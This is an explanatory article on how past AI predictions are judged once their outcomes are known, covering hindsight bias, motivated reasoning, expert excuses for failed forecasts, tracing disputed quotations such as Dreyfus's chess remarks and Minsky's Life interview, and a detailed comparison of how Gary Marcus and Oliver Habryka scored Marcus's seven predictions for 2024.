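# Judging past predictions about AI, and how they are reread once the outcome is known

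## Why people disagree about whether a prediction came true

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements about what computers will be able to do, how soon, and how this will affect people. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s. So have company executives, journalists, critics of the industry, and people who fear that AI could lead to catastrophe. Investors and governments act on some of these predictions.

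When the date arrives, somebody has to decide whether the prediction came true, came partly true or failed. Forecasters call that decision the resolution. Predictions about AI are often harder to resolve than predictions about a horse race. The predictor's supporters and critics read the same words, reach opposite conclusions and suspect each other of cheating. Some people probably do cheat, but much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the prediction, and much of the rest comes from habits of memory and reasoning that affect honest people too.

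### The parts of a prediction

A complete prediction has five parts: an event, a scope (how much, where, for whom), a deadline, a probability, and any conditions that have to hold first. Most public predictions leave at least one unclear.

Take an invented example. At the start of 2023 a software executive says: "If investment keeps up, AI will probably do most legal work within a few years." Four years pass. Lawyers at large firms now have AI draft most of their documents and then check the drafts. Small firms and courts have changed little. Investment fell for one year and then recovered. Everyone accepts these (equally invented) facts, and the executive's supporters and critics still disagree:

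| Part | The words | A supporter's reading | A critic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "do" | produce the draft | finish the job without a lawyer |
| Scope | "most legal work" | most documents at large firms | most hours across the profession, courts included |
| Deadline | "within a few years" | five or so, so time remains | three, so time ran out |
| Probability | "probably" | a bit over half, so a miss means little | about 90%, so a miss is embarrassing |
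| Condition | "if investment keeps up" | the bad year broke the condition | investment recovered, so the condition held |

Two readings of each of five parts make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of one short sentence. Some of the 32 are true, some are false, some are not yet due, and some no longer apply because the condition failed. No fact about law or software separates the two camps. (A supporter who used every reading in the third column at once would be claiming that the prediction came true, isn't due yet and never applied, but people rarely lay out their readings side by side like this.)

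When people disagree about whether a prediction came true, the critic tends to read it strictly, by the literal sense of the words, while the supporter tends to read it charitably, in the most defensible sense the author could have meant. Both are normal ways to read, but they can lead to very different scores. One set of seven AI predictions has received both 7 out of 7 and 3.25 out of 7. People can avoid this kind of disagreement by writing resolution criteria in advance, meaning the conditions, sources and date that will decide the matter, but those who make predictions on stage or on social media almost never do.

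### Hindsight bias

Loose wording matters more because judges are bad at putting themselves back in the predictor's position. Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember or judge an outcome as more foreseeable than it was beforehand. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel.

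In the first, students read about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability for each of four outcomes. One group got the passage alone. Each of the other four groups got one extra sentence at the end, giving one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of those four groups the sentence was false. All five groups had the same job, which was to judge the odds in the light of the passage. These are the average answers from one set of 100 students:

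| Outcome | Probability from students with no ending | Probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with other students and three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases). That made 24 comparisons, and in all of them students rated the reported outcome as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

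Raising the odds of an outcome after learning that it happened is not necessarily a mistake. Somebody who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about Gurkhas, and can reasonably raise the odds for the next such war. Fischhoff concedes this, and the other two experiments address it. In the second, new students read an ending and were asked to answer as if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who really hadn't known. In the third, students who had read the ending guessed how students who hadn't read it had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This last task is very close to what critics do when they look at a failed forecast and say that anyone could have seen the result coming.

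Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. One line in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who had read that the British won rated the line's relevance at 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Something similar plausibly happens with old predictions, as readers who know the result take the clause that fits it to be the main claim and treat the other clauses as minor details.

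Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures, one of them from 2025, and one success, a 2021 repeat of the second experiment with 890 people. The exact size of the effect in the Gurkha task is therefore uncertain. But telling people to ignore the outcome seems to do little good outside that task too. *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an experiment about legal negligence and a flood. In it, 57% of the people who knew that the flood had happened found negligence, as did 56% of those whom the experimenters also told to avoid hindsight bias.

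People treat their own forecasts much as the Gurkha students treated a war they had no part in. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, Israeli students put a probability on 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space program. Some time later, the researchers asked the students, without warning, to write down the same probabilities again. They then asked which of the events had happened.

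About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the two groups were small. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. For those, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, which could easily be chance.

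The most important effect here is that the students' remembered forecasts made events look less surprising than they had been. By their own account, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible took place, but hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% did. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a research unit of the CIA, cites the study for its own analysts and adds that analysts rarely appear very surprised by events. Writing down a forecast did not seem to protect students' memory of it, since students who had made no forecast and had to reconstruct what they would have said showed about the same bias. Finding out what someone predicted therefore requires checking the record.

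### Motivated reasoning

Hindsight bias can affect even a judge who doesn't care who was right. Most people who argue about AI predictions do care, which creates a second problem.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to be accurate use the methods they think are best, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. To reach the conclusion they want, people search their memory for supporting facts and choose rules of inference that help. They do this without noticing, and they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

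Kunda argues that people cannot believe whatever they like. They need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't construct one, they often accept the unwelcome answer. A precise forecast leaves a partisan little room to construct one, but the sentence about legal work can be read in 32 ways, and there is a respectable case for many of them.

In the best-known experiment on this, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*) showed two studies of the death penalty to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. One study found that executions deter murder and the other found that they don't. The researchers had made up both studies, and they varied which research method went with which conclusion. The students rated how well each study had been conducted, from −8 to 8. According to Guess and Coppock's (2020) table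 of the results, supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other one −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3.

Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online in 2014, with 50 supporters and 68 opponents, and found the same pattern. So people seem to judge evidence partly by its conclusion. This can be reasonable, because a study that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence is more likely to contain an error and deserves a closer look. It becomes a problem when both sides do it and each regards its own extra scrutiny as simple rigour.

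The 1979 paper's second claim, that mixed evidence makes people's views more extreme, has held up less well than its first. The students did report moving further apart, but Guess and Coppock argue that these self-reports don't show that the evidence made their views more extreme. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence, opinions shifted toward the evidence. An earlier follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that polarization does occur, but infrequently. If these findings are right, partisans arguing over an old prediction will judge the evidence unfairly but can still change their minds.

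### How experts defend failed forecasts

The original experiments by Fischhoff and by Lord and colleagues used students, whereas the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people whose job was to know about politics and economics. The research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covered 284 experts and ran for almost 20 years. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Most questions could be resolved within one, three or five years.

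The public heard a slightly exaggerated version of the findings, that many experts barely beat random guessing. Cato Unbound introduced the subject to its readers this way. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the same data, says the findings were complex and reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts were certainly overconfident. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* quotes results showing that experts who called themselves at least 80% sure were right 45% of the time.

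*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* summarises research in which Tetlock followed experts' reactions as their conditional forecasts came due. Experts whose forecasts had failed kept nearly as much confidence in their view of the world as those whose forecasts had succeeded. They relied on a small set of recurring defences, each of which is plausible and sometimes correct.

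One defence of a failed prediction is that its condition was not met. The expert said that B would follow if A happened, and A did not happen. This defence is fair if the original statement included the condition and a neutral person can check that it was not met. The prediction then counts neither for nor against the expert. A condition that was first mentioned after the prediction failed should be ignored.

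Experts also blamed outside shocks. A war or a pandemic can upset a sensible forecast, and this defence is reasonable when the shock is unrelated to the forecast's subject. The executive with the legal prediction could fairly point to a pandemic. A new law that stopped AI from giving legal advice would be a much weaker excuse, because a forecast about legal work has to account for how lawyers and legislators will respond. The defence is also weaker for someone who claimed to be 95% sure, since that confidence implied that shocks of any kind were unlikely to matter.

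The most tempting defense of a failed forecast is that it almost came true. In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. An expert who said yes could later point to August 1991, when hardliners launched a coup that collapsed within days, and argue that with better plotters the forecast would have come true. That may be so, but the argument needs evidence of closeness that doesn't depend on the expert's own theory. Such evidence sometimes exists. Quebec voted against sovereignty in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%, so forecasting a Yes vote was clearly not absurd. The forecast still failed, but the close result can restore some of the forecaster's reputation for understanding the situation. Anyone who wants credit for near misses should also give up some credit for narrow hits, which few people volunteer to do.

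People also defend a prediction by saying it was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. That defence is reasonable if the claim was mainly about direction and the date was a rough guess, but weak if the date was the reason anyone listened, as with a student who dropped out of law school because of the executive's "few years". The defence also has to include a new date, because otherwise the prediction can never be shown to be wrong.

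Another defence is that the prediction was the right mistake to make. Someone who warned of a disaster that never came may say that ignoring a real danger would have been far worse. This can fully justify a decision, just as a family that buys fire insurance and never has a fire has not blundered. But it does not justify the probability they gave, because someone who thought the danger was 10% likely and worth preparing for should have said 10%. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, shows how to judge the two separately. Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes his verdict that the conclusion of one failed assessment by American intelligence agencies was both reasonable and wrong. Jervis still criticised the analysts: "There were not only errors but correctable ones." Correcting them would have left the agencies less certain, which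 would have been an improvement.

Tetlock's catalogue of defences also includes bad luck, as CXO Advisory notes in a review of the 2005 book. This defence is the hardest to answer in a single case. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of generals who expect to win a battle and lose it. One defeat can't show whether a general judged badly or was unlucky. The remedy is to collect all the battles that generals gave a 70% chance of winning and see whether they won about 70% of them. (The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, quantifies this sort of comparison.) So forecasters can claim bad luck only if they gave a probability, rather than saying "definitely", and let others count the rest of their forecasts.

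### Motivated reinterpretation

When a prediction is loosely worded and the person judging it cares about the answer, they may choose a reading, knowingly or not, because of the verdict it gives. This is motivated reinterpretation. The idea is useful, but accusing someone of it is dangerous because the accusation is about their motives, which others can't see directly.

Psychologists have had trouble proving motive even in the laboratory. Kunda recounts how, in the 1970s, critics found explanations that didn't involve motives for all the experiments that seemed to show people believing what they wanted to believe. The subjects might have found the self-serving conclusion more plausible because of what they already believed. Motive is much harder to establish from a blog post or an interview. A generous reading of an ally's prediction may come from loyalty, or from years of reading that ally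 and knowing how they use words.

A 2025 dispute about a study resembles disputes about whether a prediction came true. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote in the *New York Times* that 95% of companies running AI pilot projects had found little or no return, citing researchers at MIT. The newsletter Understanding AI replied that the study did include this finding, but that the figure applied only to custom-built business tools. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT had succeeded 40% of the time. The newsletter concluded that companies were in the early phases of learning a new technology, which was roughly what its author already thought about AI. Marcus's reading also fit his existing views. Neither text can show whether the writer reached his conclusion before or after interpreting the study.

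A judge does better to test a reading of a prediction than to question the motives behind it. The test is whether the original words support the reading and whether anyone, including the predictor, read them that way before the outcome was known. Kunda's review describes experiments by Tetlock in which telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. A judge should therefore decide what a prediction means before looking up what happened or, if it is too late for that, ask someone who hasn't followed events to interpret it.

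The other check, the swap test, is whether you would accept the same reading if an opponent had made the claim. If the MIT numbers had been reversed, with 95% of the custom tools paying off and most of the ChatGPT pilots failing, would Marcus have let an AI company advertise that 95% of corporate AI pilots succeed? Would the newsletter have made the same allowance for early phases if it had thought the failing product had no future?

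## Finding what was actually said

Both checks require the predictor's own words, but some famous AI predictions circulate in versions that nobody can trace to the person named. A judge needs the prediction's exact wording, date and setting, any hedges, and the question the person was answering. An executive who says "five years" when asked for the earliest possible date has made a much weaker claim than one who says it when asked for the expected date.

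### How to recover a prediction

1. Find the recording, or the text the predictor wrote. A transcript will do for most purposes, but check the crucial sentence against the audio, because "can" and "can't" sound alike.
2. If the source is a web page, look for an archived copy from close to the date. Authors edit pages without saying so.
3. Read the surrounding paragraph, the heading above it and the interviewer's question. Read the summary and conclusion too, since authors often put their boldest forecasts there.
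4. Look for later corrections by the author, and note whether they appeared before or after the outcome was known.
5. Write down the wording, the date and the source before looking up what happened.

All this can take an afternoon for one sentence. A dispute from the 1960s shows why it is worth the trouble.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the chess program

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the American research institute RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research kept producing early successes and then stalling. Chess was one of his main examples. He reported that the best-known chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved since, and that a newer one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) "plays a stupid game". The sentence that caused the trouble begins "Still no chess program can play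 even amateur chess". After a comma, Dreyfus added that "the world championship tournament is only two years away", a dig at the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years.

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. Seymour Papert, an MIT AI researcher who had arranged the game, tells the story with some relish in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves and, as its only comment, a phrase from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". The quotation left out the word "Still" and everything about the championship.

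Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert questioned this, asking whether it was "a mere statement of fact, or one with an intention and a significance", and whether Dreyfus would have written it had he known that a strong program was about to appear. In an endnote, Papert noted that "no program can" can mean either that no existing program does something or that no program possibly could.

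Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revised edition of a 1972 book, concedes the defeat and describes the loser as "a rank amateur". In a note, Dreyfus complains that Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* had interpreted him as saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. He calls his sentence "simply a correct report of the state of the art" in 1965. (When he quotes the sentence again to prove this, he leaves out the word "tournament". The slip is harmless, but it is a reason to check the original even when authors quote themselves.)

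Dreyfus is right that the sentence described the state of the field in 1965. It is in the present tense, under the heading "The current state of the field of artificial intelligence", and both "Still" and "two years away" tie it to that year. SIGART cut the words that made this obvious. It is less clear whether the description was accurate. In the same paper, Dreyfus mentions that Simon and two colleagues judged a program from 1957 to have played two "passable amateur games", although they later called the programs of that period mediocre.

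The RAND paper also contains real forecasts about chess, which Dreyfus's critics would have done better to quote. It sorts intelligent activity into four areas. According to its summary, significant developments in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and a table near the end puts chess in one of those two.

Dreyfus based this forecast on an argument about circular definitions. A chess program has to judge whether a piece is in danger. That depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is coming, and at some point those judgements depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought that human players escape the circle by making their ideas only as precise as each move requires. He argued that a digital computer would have to either cut the circle somewhere and play crudely, or go round it forever and never play. He added that the difficulties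 of the time suggested the boundary of what computers could do "is near".

So his defence holds for only one sentence of the paper, not the paper as a whole. He still held to the forecast when he wrote the book, where he writes that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving and that "given the limitations of digital computers this is just what one would expect".

Mac Hack's win over one rank amateur is weak evidence that it refuted the forecast. Its tournament results are better evidence. Chess for All Ages (2017), a chess blog, found the program's US ratings in old magazines. They were 1338 in June 1967 and 1493 later that year, both provisional. Masters start at 2200, so Mac Hack played at a modest amateur level, but it did so on an ordinary digital computer.

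Papert thought this left Dreyfus with no good answer. If Mac Hack was a "significant development", Dreyfus had already been wrong once by relying on the theory behind the forecast. If it wasn't, he was denying only that computers would play extremely well, and could not justify calling researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary human competence. The argument is good, but the RAND paper never defines "significant", so the 1967 game could not settle the matter. By 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, the chess forecast had failed on any reasonable reading.

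Later retellings have overstated Dreyfus's claim. CASTAC, a blog by anthropologists who study technology, says he believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". His RAND paper says only that one program had lost to one child.

Dreyfus was careless with other people's words too. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying in 1959 that chess programs could match textbook play into the middle game. As Papert points out, Dreyfus left out the next sentence, in which Wiener admitted that "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities".

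Papert also describes a mistake that both an enthusiast and a sceptic made. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had praised a program by Herbert Gelernter for discovering a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Dreyfus mocked Ashby because the proof was about 1,600 years old. According to Papert, no program had found it. Researchers at a 1956 workshop had produced the proof by hand, using rules proposed by Marvin Minsky, before anyone had written such a program. As people repeated the story, they came to credit a program with inventing the proof. Gelernter's papers, which Dreyfus listed in his bibliography, don't mention the theorem.

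### The forecast in Life magazine

Anyone can open Dreyfus's paper and check what he wrote. The most quoted forecast attributed to Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, is harder to check because it comes to us through a reporter.

In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's long article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Darrach, 1970). Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky said it would read Shakespeare, tell jokes and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach put this prediction to other researchers. Many thought the timetable a bit wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common response.

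Minsky later disputed the quotation. Without a recording of the interview, outsiders have his word against Darrach's, and there are reasons to doubt both. Minsky had an obvious motive to disown a forecast that failed badly. Darrach printed the words as a direct quotation from a recent conversation, but he was not a careful reporter. His article calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and in it he describes getting gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was thinking the same thing he was. He could also have got a number in the quotation wrong.

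Parts of the quotation can be checked separately. The idea of a machine that rapidly educates itself does sound like Minsky. In a 1968 editorial, reproduced in Dreyfus's book, he wrote that machines may learn to improve their own problem-solving and that this could start "a spiral of acceleration". The timeline of three to eight years has no comparable support. In his 1967 book, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That is a much looser deadline, though he could have grown more optimistic over the next three years, or been more careful in print than in conversation.

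The forecast failed, since no such machine existed in 1978. It is unclear whether Minsky made it, so a fair account would say that *Life* attributed the forecast to him and that he disputed it. Most lists are less careful. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that catalogues failed and still-open forecasts, marks it as falsified, with a predicted arrival of 1978. The full entry, *Marvin Minsky*, presents the words as his and cites a *Life* interview. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on AIWS.net, also treats the quotation as fact, and misnames the robot "Shakey the Dog".

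Other versions differ more from the original. In Dreyfus's book, "several distinguished computer scientists" predict such a machine in three to fifteen years, which merges Minsky's supposed range with his colleagues' more cautious answer. According to American Heritage (2001), Minsky announced around 1967 that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This looks like a garbled version of the line "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" from the *Life* article. That line has no date attached and is a warning about what might follow if computers ever got control.

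When only a report survives, the judge should trace each copy back to its origin. Fifty websites quoting *Life* count as one source. Independent evidence might come from the reporter's notes, another interview from around the same time, or a letter of complaint to the editor. A denial sent within weeks of publication is much stronger evidence than one that first appears after the forecast's deadline. If doubt remains, the judge can calculate the person's track record with and without the disputed forecast and report both results.

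Critics who want to show that Minsky was too optimistic can use the sentence from his 1967 book instead of the *Life* quotation, although they will have to decide how long a generation is.

### Screenshots and deleted posts

Predictions are now often made in social media posts, which are easier to copy than a magazine interview but also much easier to delete. In October 2026 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who works on AI for mathematics, revived an old bet with Gary Marcus, the critic who wrote about the MIT study of company pilots. The evidence for the bet was saved screenshots, because the original thread seemed to have been deleted.

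Szegedy, who saved the screenshot, was a party to the bet. Anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking a screenshot. That is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though not to suspect Szegedy of altering the text. An archived copy of the thread would help, as would replies from the time that quote it or screenshots saved by someone uninvolved. The simplest confirmation would be for Marcus to agree that the words are genuine, since others would then have little reason to dispute them.

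Genuine screenshots can mislead because online conversations branch and a screenshot usually shows only one branch. Suppose one person offers a bet and another accepts, but an hour later, in a different branch, they agree that the bet is off unless they can find a neutral judge by Friday. Screenshots of the first two posts would wrongly suggest that the bet had no such condition. Before treating saved posts as a binding bet, anyone assessing them should look for the full terms, a clear acceptance by both sides, and any later changes.

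A thread can disappear for several reasons. Its author may have deleted it or closed or locked the account, the platform may have removed it, or the person looking for it may have been blocked. Even a confirmed deletion doesn't reveal the motive, since some people routinely delete all their old posts. It would look worse if someone deleted only the posts about a bet, just after the result came in. That would be evidence about the person's behaviour, but who won the bet would still depend on what the two sides had agreed and what had happened since.

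In a case like Szegedy's, screenshots can establish the probable wording of particular posts and, if the date is visible, when they appeared. Screenshots alone can't show that the terms are complete, that both sides accepted them, or who removed the thread and why. Anyone who sees a prediction that people may later dispute can prevent much of this uncertainty by saving the whole thread that day to a public web archive, where neither side controls the copy.

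## Deciding what a vague prediction meant

Saving a whole thread preserves the words, but they may still be too vague to judge. On 10 March 2024 Gary Marcus tweeted seven short predictions for the year. Nobody disputes what he wrote, but Marcus later counted all seven as correct, while Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and scored the list at Marcus's request, gave it 3.25 out of 7.

When Marcus wrote the tweet, OpenAI's GPT-4 was a year old and many people were waiting for GPT-5. GPT-5 did not come out in 2024. OpenAI instead released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. On 20 December it announced a stronger one, o3. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, written at the turn of the year, Marcus called his seven predictions "pretty much right on the money", with "a possible asterisk" for o3, which had not been released.

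The table gives both cases. Marcus's column includes points he made later in reply to Habryka.

| Prediction | Marcus's case | Habryka's case | Habryka's score | Where the words are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-10 GPT-4 level models | There are many now; the number was too low, but few existed at the time | More than 20 models, from more than 10 companies | 0.35 | Is 10 an upper limit? |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | GPT-5 never arrived | Reasoning models were a huge advance | 0 | Is the claim "no massive advance" or "no GPT-5"? |
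| Price wars | There is one | Competition on price was aggressive, though the best models stayed expensive | 1 | How fierce is a war? |
| Very little moat for anyone | Nobody has much of one | Probably, but the same companies stayed in the race | 0.8 | A technical advantage, or any kind? |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | None exists | Agreed | 1 | Nothing that mattered |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Companies ran trials, and trials are not adoption | Among the fastest adoptions of any technology in US history | 0 | Does "modest" describe "adoption" or "lasting"? |
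| Modest profits, split 7-10 ways | Most of the companies lost money | Nvidia made a fortune, and few companies shared the profits | 0.1 | Whose profits? |

(A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Hallucinations are false statements that a model makes up. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use.)

The two totals are 3.75 points apart, and 3.55 of those points come from four items: the number of models, the massive advance, adoption and profits.

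Two critics can agree that Marcus did badly and still disagree about which predictions failed. A third scorer, a social media user called lhl who is no admirer of Marcus, graded the first four items 1, 0, ½ and ½. The total of 2 is almost the same as Habryka's 2.15 for those items. But lhl gave full marks for the number of models, where Habryka gave 0.35, and only half a point for price wars, where Habryka gave full marks.

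### Stating the opposite

Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better described 2024. This is a good way to find out how much a prediction ruled out. The opposite of "price wars" is that AI companies didn't need to keep cutting prices to compete. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-4 in December 2023 and $2.50 for the newer GPT-4o a year later. He attributes the drop to both competition and greater efficiency. "Price wars" is clearly closer to the truth than its opposite, although lhl objected that the very best models cost as much as ever, and o1 did cost $30.

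The weakness of the method is that the judge writes the opposite. When a commenter pointed out that the opposite of "no massive advance" should simply be "there was a massive advance", Habryka edited his version. He was less careful with corporate adoption, where his opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. Adoption that was substantial but not historic would fit neither this opposite nor "modest". The wording favoured Marcus, since being among the fastest in history is a high bar, but Habryka thought that AI had cleared it. His evidence was that every company in the world was trying to put AI into its products, which is an exaggeration and describes attempts rather than actual adoption.

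The opposite of Marcus's prediction about profits was that companies investing heavily in AI would see either very low or very high returns, and that very few or very many of them would take most of the profit. Habryka argued that returns were very high. Marcus's own evidence fits very low returns, which would also count against his prediction. If most of the companies lost money, they weren't making modest profits or splitting them seven to ten ways. Marcus was right that the companies building the models didn't make large profits, but he had predicted modest profits rather than losses.

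### What the words meant in March 2024

The next step is to list what the prediction could have meant when it was made, and to look for evidence from around that date about which meaning people had in mind.

The prediction of "7-10 GPT-4 level models" could mean between seven and ten models, at least seven, or seven to ten companies with such a model. "GPT-4 level" is vague too. Habryka counted more than 20, mainly from a list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. Willison used a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, and found 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4. lhl named 13 models from nine developers, leaving out OpenAI's, and called the prediction broadly right.

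Some evidence supports the companies reading. Marcus used the same range in his last prediction, about profits "split 7-10 ways", which suggests he imagined seven to ten rivals with similar products. With OpenAI added, lhl's list comes to exactly ten developers. But a month after the tweet, Marcus wrote in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that "about 5 - 7" recent models were on a par with GPT-4. He was counting models there, and if the prediction also meant models, the number at the end of 2024 was well above ten.

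The April count also bears on how bold the prediction was. Replying to Habryka in 2025, Marcus recalled that there were only about two GPT-4 level models when he made it, and that his number surprised people. But *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024), published two days before the tweet, listed four new models, from four companies, that performed near or above GPT-4's level. Going from five models, including GPT-4 itself, to seven in the rest of the year would be a small increase, and by Marcus's own count there might have been seven by April. His memory was not absurd, though, because Willison also wrote that GPT-4 had no such rivals a month earlier.

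"No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" is the hardest of the seven predictions to judge. The words in brackets could be the test for the claim or just an example of it. Marcus treated them as the test. He told Habryka that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by saying otherwise, and that he deserved credit for naming an explicit yardstick.

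He has a point that people expected GPT-5 in 2024. Nover wrote in *The world of AI in 2024*, an outlook for the year, that OpenAI was expected to release it. Habryka doubted that many people had expected it so soon, but a commenter found a prediction market that in January 2024 gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 before January 2025. By May the median forecast for its release was December, so the odds of a 2024 release were roughly even. Predicting no GPT-5 in 2024 was therefore risky, but Marcus reduced the risk by adding "or disappointing GPT-5" without saying who would have to be disappointed. When the model came out in August 2025, Marcus (2025) described its "late and underwhelming arrival" in *GPT-5*.

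However, Marcus's own writing from the time makes it hard to treat the brand name as the whole test. In his April essay, he measures progress against the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and complains that nothing since had matched them. By that standard, a large enough jump by a model with any name would count as a massive advance. He uses two measures, MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-4 was already near the top of the scale, and Connections, a *New York Times* word puzzle he chose partly because models still had plenty of room to improve. In the discussion of Habryka's scores, a commenter who had tested o1-pro, a version of o1 released in December 2024, reported that it did far better at Connections than earlier models. This is one person's test on one puzzle, but Marcus had picked the puzzle himself before anyone knew how the year would end.

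Another commenter suggested a more precise version of the prediction, that nobody would release a model in 2024 that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, with the gain coming from scaling up the same kind of training. The commenter thought this version would have been fairly clearly correct, but that few people they knew would have disputed it. Charitable readings often have this problem, because each added qualification makes a prediction easier to defend but less impressive. The unqualified claim that there would be no massive advance was bold in March 2024. Six days after the tweet, the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said that the year since GPT-4 would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

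Marcus did not spell out that his prediction about profits excluded chip makers until his review, after the year was over. Such a late exception would normally be suspicious, but the original wording supports him because it referred to seven to ten companies. About that many were building large models, and fewer were in Nvidia's kind of business. A commenter who rejected most of Marcus's other complaints agreed with him on this one.

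### The argument that followed

Marcus did not take the 3.25 well. He called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and "redolent of motivated reasoning", said that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits, and pointed out that a company testing a product has not adopted it. He also said he would gladly respond to a balanced review of his predictions going back to 1998. (davegoldblatt has since had the AI models Claude and ChatGPT grade 2,218 claims from his newsletter.)

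Some commenters sided with Marcus. One hadn't expected to agree with him over Habryka but did on almost every item, and recalled growing steadily less impressed with AI during 2024. Another thought reasoning models failed in much the same ways as ordinary ones, and suspected OpenAI of releasing them to distract investors from the missing GPT-5. Others sided with Habryka. They pointed out that someone who gives a range with an upper limit can't complain when people hold him to it, and that Marcus had never simply predicted that there would be no GPT-5.

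The best comment explained the disagreement without assuming that anyone was arguing in bad faith. Since the middle of 2023, people around Habryka had expected dozens of GPT-4 level models, because they had looked at how many chips Nvidia planned to make, so seven to ten sounded low to them. The people around Marcus had apparently expected far fewer, so seven to ten sounded daring to him. Each man could sincerely think his reading of the prediction was right. The comment shows that Habryka's score isn't evidence of bias, though he may still have been biased.

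The swap test gives a firmer answer than trying to work out who was biased. Nover's outlook for 2024 was nearly the opposite of Marcus's second prediction. Nover expected "more potent" AI models, including GPT-5. More potent models did arrive, but GPT-5 did not. A reader who gives Marcus the full point because there was no GPT-5 should therefore give Nover nothing, despite o1 and o3, and a reader who gives Marcus nothing should give Nover the full point, even though the model he named never appeared. Most people will probably find both results a bit harsh, which is a good reason to give each forecast half a point. One commenter proposed the same score for Marcus, arguing that half of a two-part prediction had come true.

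The test also works on profits. Suppose an enthusiast had predicted in March 2024 that AI companies would make enormous profits that year, then cited Nvidia's accounts as proof while OpenAI was losing money. If the people who counted Nvidia against Marcus would not have accepted this, they should leave Nvidia out of his score too.

### "Likely", "modest" and other elastic words

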